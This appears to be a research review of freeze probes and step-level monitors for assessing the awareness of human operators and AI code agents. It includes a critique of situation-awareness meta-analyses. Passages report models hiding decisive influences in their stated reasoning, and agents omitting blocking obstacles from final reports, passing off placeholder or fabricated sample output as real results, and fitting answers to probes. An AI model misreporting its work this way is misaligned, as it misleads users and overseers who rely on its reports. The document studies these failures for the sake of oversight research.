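Early experiments gave good reason to doubt models' stated reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and wrote explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Models trained to reason at length disclose such influences more often, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When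 a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a quiz question needs much less written working than a software repair. An agent that has to combine findings from thirty steps probably relies more on its notes. But the results show that a plausible explanation can leave out the decisive influence. Training that penalises what a model writes can make such omissions more common.

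The 2026 evidence on code agents is less direct. The studies above test whether the reasoning is correct, consistent or useful, but none establishes that it caused the next action. In the *RACE-Bench* runs, the three agents explained the concepts in a request in only 1, 9 and 5 of the 528 tasks, yet their average scores for understanding the goal were all above 9 out of 10. Much of what guided them evidently never appeared as an explanation. Judges that read reasoning also have limits. Pandya and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Mittal and Arike in which leading models were much better at detecting that a chain of reasoning contained an error than at locating it.

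Omissions also affect the final report, where a user is most likely to look. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests these models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Every sentence in such a report may be true. If an agent was supposed to test an import routine on a customer's data, could not find the data and used a made-up sample instead, "the import routine passes its tests" is accurate but badly misleading, and a judge looking for contradictions within the report will find none. *CodeTracer* found a more serious version of this problem in tasks that no model could solve, where agents often presented placeholder output as real results.

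Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions that OpenAI measured. This suggests that the models often had the information but did not treat it as something to report. In that case, a direct question such as "Did anything prevent you from doing the work as requested?" should get them to report much of it, just as forked agents could answer many questions that their progress reports did not answer.

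### Step-level checks and freeze probes compared

The methods differ in where the right answer comes from, how much of the run they cover, what they cost and what the agent has to produce:

| Method | Source of truth | Coverage | Main extra cost | What the agent produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe on a fork | Snapshot of the task state | Chosen steps and any fact in the query bank | Writing the questions; a copy and an answer for each | Answers to set questions |
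| *ANTE* | Result of the next command | Every step, but few pass-or-fail verdicts | Training the model; a short note at each step | A forecast for its own action |
| *RACE-Bench* | Reference based on an accepted patch | The whole run, including the patch | A reference for every task; a judge | Nothing extra |
| *CodeTracer* | Human labels, used to test the tool | The whole run, after it fails | 31,000 to 57,000 tokens per run | Nothing extra |
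| Conflict judge | None outside the agent's text and actions | Steps with written reasoning | One reading of the run by a judge | Nothing extra |
| Semi-formal reasoning | Test results, for the final verdict | One comparison at a time | 2.8 times as many steps | A traced argument |
| DeskCheck | Test results, for the final patch | Four stages of the repair | 2 to 28 cents per problem | Simulated executions |

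Step-level checks are better than freeze probes at following a run over time. Three freezes in a 52-step run would leave long gaps, while a judge can read the whole run and a forecast can accompany every command. Step-level checks are also better at catching an agent that knows about a problem and continues anyway, because they look at actions as well as statements.

These checks can examine only the commands the agent chooses to run and what it chooses to write down, so they usually miss a subject it never thinks about. A query bank drawn from the task can include such subjects, like a module the agent hasn't opened or a server that is still running old code. A reference account is also partly independent of the agent, but it describes how the developers did the work, while a snapshot describes the repository this agent has produced. The snapshot is therefore the better standard for checking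 an agent's account against the actual task state. Among the step-level checks here, only the forecasts in *ANTE* come close to that standard.

A drawback of the freeze probe is that its question is artificial. A forked agent may work out the answer only because the tester asked. Reasoning written during the run existed before the next action and was not produced for the tester, although it may not have caused that action.

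The two approaches work well in sequence. A developer could run the lightweight checks on every run and save a snapshot at each step. When a trusted forecast turns out wrong or a judge flags a conflict, the developer can fork the agent from the snapshot just before that point and question the fork about the relevant facts. Late flags matter less here because the developer is diagnosing the run, not trying to save it. In the database run, the developer could ask a fork taken at step 37 whether it still expected to find the log file and what it expected to learn from another integrity check. Some freezes should still be random, because an agent that misunderstands its task without noticing will set off neither kind of alarm.

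## Do the answers predict performance in human operators?

A freeze-probe score is useful to a designer only if it predicts how well people do the job. Pilots who know where the enemy is should generally win more fights than pilots who don't. Researchers have tested this link in many experiments. Those who have reviewed the results agree that the link is positive on average but disagree about how strong it is, mainly because of how Endsley counted the results in a large review.

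### Endsley's review of 243 studies

Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (online 2019, print 2021) finds that SAGAT, which hides the displays, and SPAM, which leaves them visible, predict performance equally well. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) summarise the review's main result in *Human factors and ergonomics*. Objective measures of situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies, with a mean correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one).

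SAGAT had higher sensitivity than SPAM, meaning that a larger share of its studies detected a difference the researchers expected, for example between two displays. Endsley reports 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM, but this comparison favors SAGAT because the 94% comes only from the 64 studies that followed her procedure and had large enough samples. Small studies often miss real differences, so excluding them would raise the figure for any method. Sensitivity across all 152 SAGAT studies was 85.5%, which is probably fairer to compare with SPAM's 64%.

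Endsley also found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked (40%), while SAGAT did so in none of 11. If the two methods were equally disruptive, all six harmful results would come from SPAM studies by chance only about 2% of the time. However, the SAGAT count only rules out statistically significant effects, and Endsley's own experiment with six pilots could easily have missed a moderate one. She found no evidence that SAGAT scores depend on working memory, despite an old suspicion that the method mostly tests memory.

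Endsley invented SAGAT, so it is useful that other researchers have gone back to the same papers.

### Counting only the successes

In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues object to two steps in Endsley's method. She gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one positive correlation between awareness and performance was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time. A paper whose best result fell just short got half marks. A paper with one significant result out of ten therefore scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. Endsley then averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so.

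Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues re-examined. With so few people, the measured correlation varies a lot from one sample to the next, and a single test comes out significant only about 41% of the time. It fails the other 59%. But papers typically reported about three correlations for each measure of awareness. If the three tests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

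1 − (0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59) ≈ 0.79

With six tests, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 96%. So a paper can appear more predictive just by reporting more correlations, even if awareness and performance are unrelated. In that case, each test still has a 5% chance of success, and at least one of ten will succeed about 40% of the time.

Tests on the same 24 people are rarely independent, because someone who does well on one measure will often do well on another. The true chance for three tests is therefore probably between 41% and 79%. The objection still holds, because the 89% would partly reflect how many tests each paper reported.

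Another problem is that averaging only the significant or nearly significant correlations inflates the average. With 24 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.34 to be significant and about 0.27 to be nearly significant, so a correlation of 0.15 would be left out. The thresholds are higher in smaller studies, which can therefore contribute only large correlations.

Endsley selected results on the grounds that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. That is sensible, because a pilot who knows how much fuel is left won't necessarily shoot down more aircraft. But a reviewer who uses this argument has to decide, before looking at the results, which kinds of awareness should predict which kinds of performance. Endsley used statistical significance to decide, which Bakdash and colleagues rightly call circular, because it excludes evidence against the link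 as irrelevant.

### The same papers with every result included

Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations that 38 papers from Endsley's list reported in detail. Only 117 passed the filter. The mean of all 241 was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that 92% of the 241 were below 0.46, but this seems high. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread they report, the share would be closer to 80%.

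The filtered and unfiltered means differed less for SPAM than for SAGAT, so the filter seems to have helped SAGAT more. This also casts some doubt on Endsley's finding that the two are equally predictive.

The average correlation of 0.29 has weaknesses. Bakdash and colleagues did not search for further studies, because they wanted to compare two ways of analysing the same ones. In 14 papers, they found 139 correlations that the researchers had evidently tested but not reported in detail, usually because the results were not significant. Including these would probably lower the average. Ten papers, with 79 of the 241 correlations, treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. One had ten participants but analysed its data as if there were 54.

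### What a correlation of 0.26 means

A wider meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) drew 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers and found a mean of 0.26. It covered ten measures of situation awareness, including freeze probes, and the average correlation for each was roughly medium at best.

Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one measure that the other can account for. The correlation here is 0.26, and its square is about 0.07, so differences in awareness scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance.

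| Estimate | Mean correlation | Shared variance | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley, selected results | 0.46 | 21% | 65% |
| Bakdash and colleagues, all results from 38 of her papers | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Bakdash, wider search | 0.26 | 7% | 58% |

The last column assumes both measures follow a bell curve. Even Endsley's estimate would be a poor basis for deciding which of two controllers to promote.

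The results behind the average also vary widely between studies. In the wider meta-analysis, the plausible range for a single result was −0.15 to 0.60, so a probe could predict performance fairly well in one study, while in another, people with better answers could perform slightly worse.

None of these correlations shows that improving someone's awareness would improve their performance. Experienced operators may both give better answers and do the job better, without one causing the other. Bakdash warns that training or displays that raise awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

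### Endsley's reply and the reviews of 2026

Endsley replied briefly in a 2025 article with Farzan Sasangohar, which defends the human factors profession against Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma, who had cited both of the Bakdash papers. Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash's analysis ignores how different aspects of awareness logically relate to different aspects of performance. They then restate the 89% and 0.46 figures.

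They have a point about the lower estimates. A near-zero correlation between awareness of fuel and the number of enemy aircraft shot down would not count against the theory, but it would lower the average. This is a reason to match questions with outcomes in advance, but in their reply they do not defend choosing the pairs afterwards by statistical significance. Until someone repeats the analysis with pairs fixed beforehand, the 0.46 is best treated as an overestimate, and the averages below 0.3 as a rough guide that may be too low for well-matched pairs.

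Moens, Lydon and Cucurachi, in *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), examined 14 systematic reviews covering more than 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. They recommend SAGAT as current best practice because it has the most extensive evidence of validity, though they note concerns about its ease of use. The favourable evidence came from two reviews by Endsley. Moens and colleagues acknowledge this and mention the criticism of her filtering, but they take some reassurance from the variety of researchers who carried out the underlying studies. That variety protects against the bias of any one laboratory, but it can't correct for how Endsley selected among the finished studies.

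Their recommendation can still be right, because it compares SAGAT with the alternatives. Self-ratings, for example, are easier to collect but seem to reflect people's confidence more than their awareness.

The same review offers a partial explanation for the weak correlations. In a study of nursing students, SAGAT's reliability, a measure of how consistently its questions rank people, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Low reliability makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one. If the reliability were 0.5 and the researchers measured performance perfectly, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.26. Awareness may therefore matter more than the measured correlations suggest, but the noisy score is still a weak predictor for anyone who has to make a decision with it.

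*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, *Ergonomics*, 2026) pooled 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Only some of the results concern performance, since the analysis also covers seven factors that may influence awareness. A moderate association fits the lower estimates better than 0.46, which Bakdash and colleagues describe as approaching a large effect. Of the seven factors, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, so a score from one task may be a poor guide to another.

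### Twelve controllers and two kinds of good performance

The experiment that Durso and colleagues ran with 12 air traffic control instructors for the US Federal Aviation Administration helps to explain why the results vary so much. It used two measures of performance. The first was the number of control actions left at the end, which went down with correct SAGAT answers about the future and up with correct answers about the present. For the second, an expert watched the controllers and noted how many of 27 aspects of their work were less than satisfactory.

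The two measures hardly agreed. Across the four scenarios that had both, the correlations between the number of criticisms and the number of actions left were −0.47, −0.05, 0.11 and 0.14. A controller could impress the expert and still leave a lot of work undone. It is therefore no surprise that the answers related differently to each measure:

| Questions | Expert's criticisms | Actions left at the end |
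|---|---|---|
| SAGAT, future | Fewer with more correct answers (weak evidence) | Fewer with more correct answers |
| SAGAT, present | No relationship found | More with more correct answers |
| SPAM, future | No relationship found | More with slower answers (weak evidence) |
| SPAM, present | Fewer with more correct answers | No relationship found |

Durso and colleagues looked more closely at the conflicting SAGAT results by dividing the controllers into groups, counting two or three correct answers out of three as good and fewer as poor. The four controllers who were good on questions about the present but poor on those about the future had an average of 24 actions left. The two with the opposite pattern had an average of only 8. The other six were good on both kinds of question or poor on both.

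The researchers suggest that controllers who focus on the present prepare less for the future. A controller who keeps checking current altitudes can answer questions about them, but has less time to prepare flights to leave the sector. This is plausible, but a difference between four people and two is weak support for it.

The two kinds of SAGAT question, together with the controllers' ratings of their own effort, accounted for 74% of the variation in actions left, but this result is weaker than it looks. Durso and colleagues chose these predictors with a stepwise procedure, which tries out possible predictors and keeps the ones that improve the fit, and they used a lenient threshold of 0.15 instead of the usual 0.05. Both kinds of question passed the stricter threshold in the final model, and the 74% is adjusted for the small sample. Even so, choosing three predictors to fit 12 people usually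 exaggerates how well they would work on anyone else. Endsley's review has a more serious version of this problem.

Differences between the scenarios could also have produced the pattern. Durso and colleagues rotated the methods among three scenarios, so different controllers did the SAGAT test with different traffic. One scenario might have had easy questions about the present and many flights still in the sector at the end. Controllers tested on that scenario would then have answered well and left more undone without neglecting the future. The expert had judged the scenarios to be about equally complex, which makes this less likely. But Durso and colleagues caution that their results may reflect differences between scenarios as well as between people.

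### The errors that half the controllers missed

The same controllers had earlier worked through two scenarios with planted errors. In one, they worked alone, and the errors included pilots reading back instructions wrongly or not following them. In the other, they had an assistant who was secretly part of the experiment and made mistakes such as entering a wrong route to Kansas City. Each scenario had four scored errors. The controllers, who averaged almost 19 years in air traffic control, noticed 50% of the errors when alone and 54% with the assistant.

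Neither SAGAT nor SPAM predicted how many errors controllers caught when working alone, as they should have if situation awareness were a single ability. When controllers worked with the assistant, correct SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20% of the variation in errors caught, although this result fell just short of significance. Answers about the future did not help predict it. Knowledge of the present, which was associated with inefficient control, may therefore have been associated with better error detection. This makes sense because controllers can see errors in the current situation.

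With SPAM, controllers who took longer to pick up the phone noticed more of the errors in the scenario with the assistant, and the delay accounted for 33% of the variation in errors noticed. A slow pick-up was therefore not a sign here that a controller was losing track. Durso and colleagues suggest that these controllers were reluctant to take their attention off the traffic.

These results are weak evidence against probes in general, because the planted errors were also a rough measure. With only four errors per scenario, one lucky catch changes a controller's score by 25 percentage points. Controllers who caught more errors alone did not catch more with the assistant (r = −0.18), but with 12 people the true correlation could be between about −0.7 and 0.4. The questions and the errors also came from different scenarios, which makes any link between them harder to find.

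### How the choice of questions can reverse a score

Suppose one controller correctly answers all three questions about the present but only one of three about the future, while another does the opposite. Both score four out of six. If the experimenter had asked only about the present, the first would have scored 100% and the second 33%. Asking only about the future would have reversed those scores.

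In the FAA experiment, a test that covered only the present would have favoured the controllers who left the most work undone. That would have misled a manager concerned about delays, though one more worried about missed errors might have been right to prefer the same controllers. Experimenters therefore can't interpret a high score until they say what it should predict.

Endsley's scoring rule would hide this problem. The rule counts only positive results, so a paper with one significant correlation in the expected direction and another in the opposite direction would still receive the full score.

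The lesson also applies to code agents. A tester should report the scores for present and future questions separately, and decide before the runs begin what each score should predict, such as a working patch or an honest final report.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, a study also needs about 115 participants, nearly five times the median sample size in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues examined. Few laboratories can recruit that many pilots or controllers, but a developer can easily run a code agent on several hundred different tasks.

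## Do the answers predict whether a code agent succeeds?

Running a code agent on several hundred tasks gives a large enough sample to measure precisely how accurate probe answers correlate with success. The correlation can still mislead, because better models and easier tasks may each lead to both accurate answers and working code. Awareness during the run matters only if an agent that attempts the same task many times succeeds more often on the attempts where its answers are accurate.

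To decide whether to stop or correct a run in progress, a developer needs a score that separates good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A score that only ranks models can still help the developer choose a model, and a score that only ranks tasks can help decide where to use computing time.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared freeze-probe answers about the task state with success across repeated attempts at the same task. The existing evidence comes from other signals, such as the code an agent visits, its hidden states and its estimates of its chances of success. Only the estimates are probe answers, and they concern the final result rather than the current state of the files and tests.

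### How task difficulty creates a correlation

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, and answers one probe question in each run. On easy tasks, it succeeds in 90% of runs and answers correctly in 90%. On hard tasks, it succeeds in 20% and answers correctly in 60%. Suppose also that, within each group, the answer has nothing to do with the result:

| Tasks | Success after a correct answer | Success after a wrong answer |
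|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 93 of 150 (62%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

Across all 200 runs, agents that answered correctly succeeded nearly twice as often as those that didn't, but once the task's difficulty is known, the answer doesn't help predict whether a run succeeds. The pooled correlation between correct answers and success is 0.24, close to the average of 0.26 in the wider review of human operators.

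Most studies of code agents report AUC instead of a correlation. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. A score can have a high AUC across tasks even if it can't distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two Django tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and another that it solved in one of ten. If every attempt receives its task's success rate as its score, the AUC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

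They split the pooled AUC into two parts:

pooled AUC = w × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUC across tasks)

Here w is the share of success-failure pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. In their data, w never exceeded 0.00068. If a monitor went from guessing to perfectly telling the success from the failure in these pairs, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUC would rise by only about 0.0003.

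Differences between models can inflate the score too. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that treated every task as equally hard had an AUC of 0.715, because some agents were better than others. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success from the agent's model and harness, the issue text, the tests, the reference patch and the repository. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.841 for this method on held-out tasks. A predictor can therefore reach a high pooled AUC before the agent starts the task.

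Whether longer runs are more likely to succeed depends on which runs are compared. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6). Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, which explains at least part of the first result. The second may reflect differences between agents, since each agent attempted each task only once and stronger agents may work longer. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the model and the task fixed, the length of a run over its first ten turns was almost useless for predicting success (AUC 0.50).

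The remedy is to run the same agent many times on each task and compare only attempts at the same task. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves drop out of this comparison. If the agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both a success and a failure is:

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

Ten attempts have an 89% chance of giving a mixed result when q is 0.2, but only a 10% chance when q is 0.99. A tester should therefore choose tasks that the agent solves about half the time. Using Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' formula for sampling error, 29 tasks with five successes and five failures each would be enough to detect a within-task AUC of 0.60 four times out of five. Those tasks total 290 runs, but finding them would take more. This estimate also assumes a finely graded score, so each attempt would need many probe questions.

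### Where the agent looks and edits

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRAJEVAL, which compares an agent's run with the reference patch, the change that the project's developers accepted. It calculates recall and precision separately for the files the agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it changed. If the patch changes two functions and the agent reads 40, including both, its reading recall is 100% and its reading precision is 5%.

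The first version of TRAJEVAL (March 2026) predicted models' overall pass rates to within 0.87 to 2.1 percentage points. This shows that the method can rank models, but these models are fairly easy to rank. With one of the harnesses, the seven models solved between 13% and 66% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and many measures of competence would separate models that far apart.

TRAJEVAL is much less informative about why a capable model fails on a particular attempt. With two of the three harnesses, between 60% and 69% of the five stronger models' failures were runs in which the agent edited at least half of the right functions but still produced an incorrect patch. Kim and colleagues note that two agents that edit the same function get identical scores even if only one of them fixes it. A freeze probe could ask the agent what the function now returns, which bears more directly on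 whether the agent fixed it.

### What the hidden states contain

Silva and colleagues' hidden-state classifiers reach AUCs of up to 0.83, but they may partly detect how hard a task looks instead of whether the current code works. They were trained and tested on different tasks, which prevents simple memorising, but they could still be detecting apparent difficulty. The data include up to ten attempts at each task, which would allow a comparison within tasks, but the published scores are calculated from attempts pooled across tasks.

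How the study labels the code also makes the scores hard to interpret. Code in a repair task normally fails its tests at the start, and each version keeps its label until the next edit. A classifier that detected only whether the agent had edited anything yet would therefore do better than chance, even if it could not tell a good edit from a bad one.

This affects the forecasts of future edits even more. The median run has only two edits, so the code is often unchanged 25 steps later, and predicting its state in those cases takes no foresight. For one of the two models, Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for predicting whether the code passes the tests fell from about 0.77 at the current step to 0.55 at 25 steps ahead on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. To test whether the agent anticipates its edits, a tester would have to score only the cases where the code's state changes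 in between.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the SWE-bench Verified runs from the same collection to compare runs within each task. They trained classifiers on the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns to predict whether the run would succeed. The average AUC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Some classifiers could identify the repository perfectly from the same hidden states, so they could easily pick up on the task's difficulty.

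The two results are compatible because one concerns the code at the current step and the other concerns the final outcome, predicted from the first ten turns, when many agents have barely begun to edit. The later study also left out long runs because of memory limits, but it is still good evidence against a strong early signal of which attempts will succeed. For Laguna-XS.2, the sample was large enough to make a within-task AUC of 0.554 or higher unlikely.

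Hidden states seem to predict an agent's success better than the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared the two on short Bash, SQL and Python tasks with three small, fairly old models. A method based on hidden states had the highest AUC in all nine combinations of model and language, between 0.70 and 0.84 in most of them. However, each model attempted each task only once, so these scores may also reflect task difficulty.

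### Monitors that read the record

Monitors that predict failure from the visible record of a run have the same problem. In 67,074 runs by a single model on SWE-rebench, a large collection of real repair tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found within-task AUCs between 0.49 and 0.50 at every checkpoint from two to twenty turns, although the pooled AUC was about 0.67. With older Llama models on another collection, the within-task AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Across 17 models, the failures of stronger models were harder to predict, which suggests that such monitors may work poorly on current agents. The AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

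These scores are also far too low for a developer to use them to stop failing runs early. In a simulation with recorded runs and a fixed budget, stopping runs became worthwhile only when the within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks were hard was much more useful. With one model and a tight budget, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by their estimated chance of success and their cost, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

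In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues instead had the model retry individual steps on SWE-rebench when their estimated uncertainty was high. This raised the share of tasks solved by up to 15.6 percentage points across three models and made runs take 1.2 to 3 times as long. A second try might help at any step, so the gain alone doesn't show that the uncertain steps were the faulty ones. A fair comparison would be to retry the same number of randomly chosen steps.

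These monitors never ask the agent anything, so their results don't settle whether probe answers would do better.

### Asking agents for their chances

The most direct evidence comes from asking agents how likely they are to succeed. Their estimates can be judged on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, which AUC measures, is how well the estimates rank successful runs above failed ones. Calibration is how closely the estimates match the actual success rate. An agent that succeeds in 27% of its runs and says "27%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.50 because it gives successful and failed runs the same estimate.

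*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports two common measures of the error in such estimates. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the estimate and y is 1 for the outcome in question and 0 otherwise. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar estimates and averages the gap between each group's mean estimate and its actual rate, weighted by group size. The study of short coding tasks shows that well-calibrated estimates can still discriminate poorly. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, the model's adjusted output probabilities had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUC of only 0.52. The best classifier of hidden states had a worse ECE, 0.040, but a far better AUC, 0.78.

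Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates before, during and after runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent with the same underlying model gave the estimate. It could read the files but could not run the tests. The table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUC:

| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% solved) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% solved) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% solved) |
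|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 25% of the way | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| 50% of the way | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| 75% of the way | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the run | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |

Nearly all the average estimates are too high. Claude's estimates at the halfway point were much closer to its real success rate than its estimates before the run, but they were worse at separating successes from failures. The agents mostly became more cautious about every run, whether it succeeded or failed. With only 100 tasks, many of the differences in AUC could be due to chance. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUC before the run is 0.50 to 0.75.

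Seeing a finished patch sometimes made the estimate worse. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the estimate was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name the setting needed. After seeing a plausible patch, the second agent raised it to 82%, but the patch failed. Asking the agent to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, which did not help distinguish them. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, so poor calibration is fairly easy to repair, unlike poor discrimination.

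In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, after every tool call, asked the working agent itself how confident it was that it would succeed. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models got better at this early on and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but it slowly caught up on the tasks they would fail. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

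Both studies compare results across tasks, so even their modest AUCs may partly reflect task difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates recognising hard tasks from predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed, though with a small model in text games and a simulated web shop, not in code. Training rewarded the agent for stating a confidence at each step that matched the final outcome. In live runs of one game, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the pooled AUC for the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Most of the improvement came from recognising at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. The agent was much less able to tell successful from failed attempts at the same task, although it showed some sign of this ability in a second game.

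These estimates are only indirect evidence about freeze probes. An agent might know which tests fail and what its last edit did, yet misjudge whether the finished patch will pass hidden tests. It can also correctly predict failure just because the task looks hard, without knowing the current state. The forecasts in *ANTE* are closer to a question about the task state, since they concern the next command.

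### Choosing when to ask

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) notes that a single confidence score at the end cannot reveal where in a run things went wrong. Asking during the run raises the problem of which moments to compare:

| Probe point | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, such as step 15 | Works during a live run | Runs are at different stages, and some have ended |
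| Fraction, such as halfway | Every finished run has one | Depends on the final length, which nobody knows during the run |
| Random step | The tester cannot favour convenient moments | Adds noise to comparisons between attempts |
| Event, such as the first edit | Compares runs at a similar stage | Some runs never reach it |

At step 15, one agent may be about to submit its patch while another is still looking for the right file. Finished runs also disappear from later samples. In the Llama collection, 79,929 runs were available after two turns and only 35,554 after twenty. If the easy runs finish first, the average accuracy of probe answers can fall between steps 15 and 30 without any single agent getting worse. A fair comparison over time follows the same runs throughout. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this with runs lasting at least ten turns, the within-task AUC still rose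 from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the change in the sample does not explain the whole improvement.

Scoring a monitor at a fraction of the run, such as 25% of the way through, leaks information about the future into the score because the fraction depends on the run's final length. Final length alone had an AUC of 0.61. One monitor had an AUC of 0.63 at the 25% point and 0.57 at a fixed turn that showed it a similar amount of the run. The estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during runs also use fractions, so they describe finished runs better than they describe what a live monitor could do.

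If a study pools every step of every run, an agent's answers can also seem to show insight when they only reflect the step's position in the run. In Hathidara's recorded games, a predictor that used only the step's position and the length of the output had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.86, which matched or exceeded those of the trained agent's confidence in two of the three environments. Failed attempts probably ran longer, so a late step was a sign of failure. To avoid this problem, Hathidara compares attempts at the same task only at the same step.

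Freezing at random steps helps estimate how accurate an agent's answers are over a whole run, because the tester can't pick only the moments that look interesting. It is less suitable for comparing two attempts at the same task, because one freeze may come before the first edit and the other after the last.

Linking the probe to an event solves that problem, but the choice of event matters. Just after a test run, the results are in the last few lines of the agent's context, so answering which tests fail requires little more than copying. Just after an edit and before the next test run, the agent has to work out what the edit did. In the date parser example, the tester could ask at that point which of the 40 tests now pass. After a test run, asking why a test fails would reveal more than asking whether it fails.

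Some attempts never include the chosen event. Among the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, the share of steps spent checking the code ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%, so some agents would rarely trigger a probe tied to test runs. The tester should report how many attempts reached the event and how many of the attempts that didn't still succeeded.

A single probe may also come too early. Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the agent produced a patch identical to the reference and later overwrote it. An agent questioned just after the correct edit could have correctly said that the code worked, and the run would still have failed. A second probe just before submission could show whether the agent knew it had broken its own fix.

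Even with a good event, an optimistic agent that always says every test passes will be right in successful runs and wrong in failed ones, so the accuracy of its answers will seem to predict success perfectly. The tester can avoid this by comparing attempts at the same task in which the same tests fail after the first edit. Some agents will correctly report that those tests fail, and others will say that they pass. If the agents that answer correctly go on to succeed more often, their answers help predict success beyond what the state of the code alone can explain.

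## When an agent fits its answers to the probe

Comparing attempts at the same task is informative only if the agent's probe answers reflect the understanding that guides its work. An agent can also answer correctly for reasons that have more to do with the probe than with that understanding. It can come to fit its answers to the probe in four ways, and only one requires it to recognise that someone is scoring it.

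### Four routes to a tailored answer

Participants **prepare** for freezes they can predict, which is why Endsley randomised hers. A code agent that has to name the failing tests after every tenth step can run the whole suite at step 9. It may do this because it treats the question as part of the job, without trying to look good. Its answer will be true, but it won't show how well the agent keeps track of the tests when it doesn't expect a question.

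In **lookup**, the agent finds or works out its answer only after reading the question. An agent that has given no thought to the refund tests may find the result far back in its transcript and report it, or it may work out an answer that is not written anywhere. Both are honest and often what a user would want, but the answer is weak evidence of what the agent had in mind before the question.

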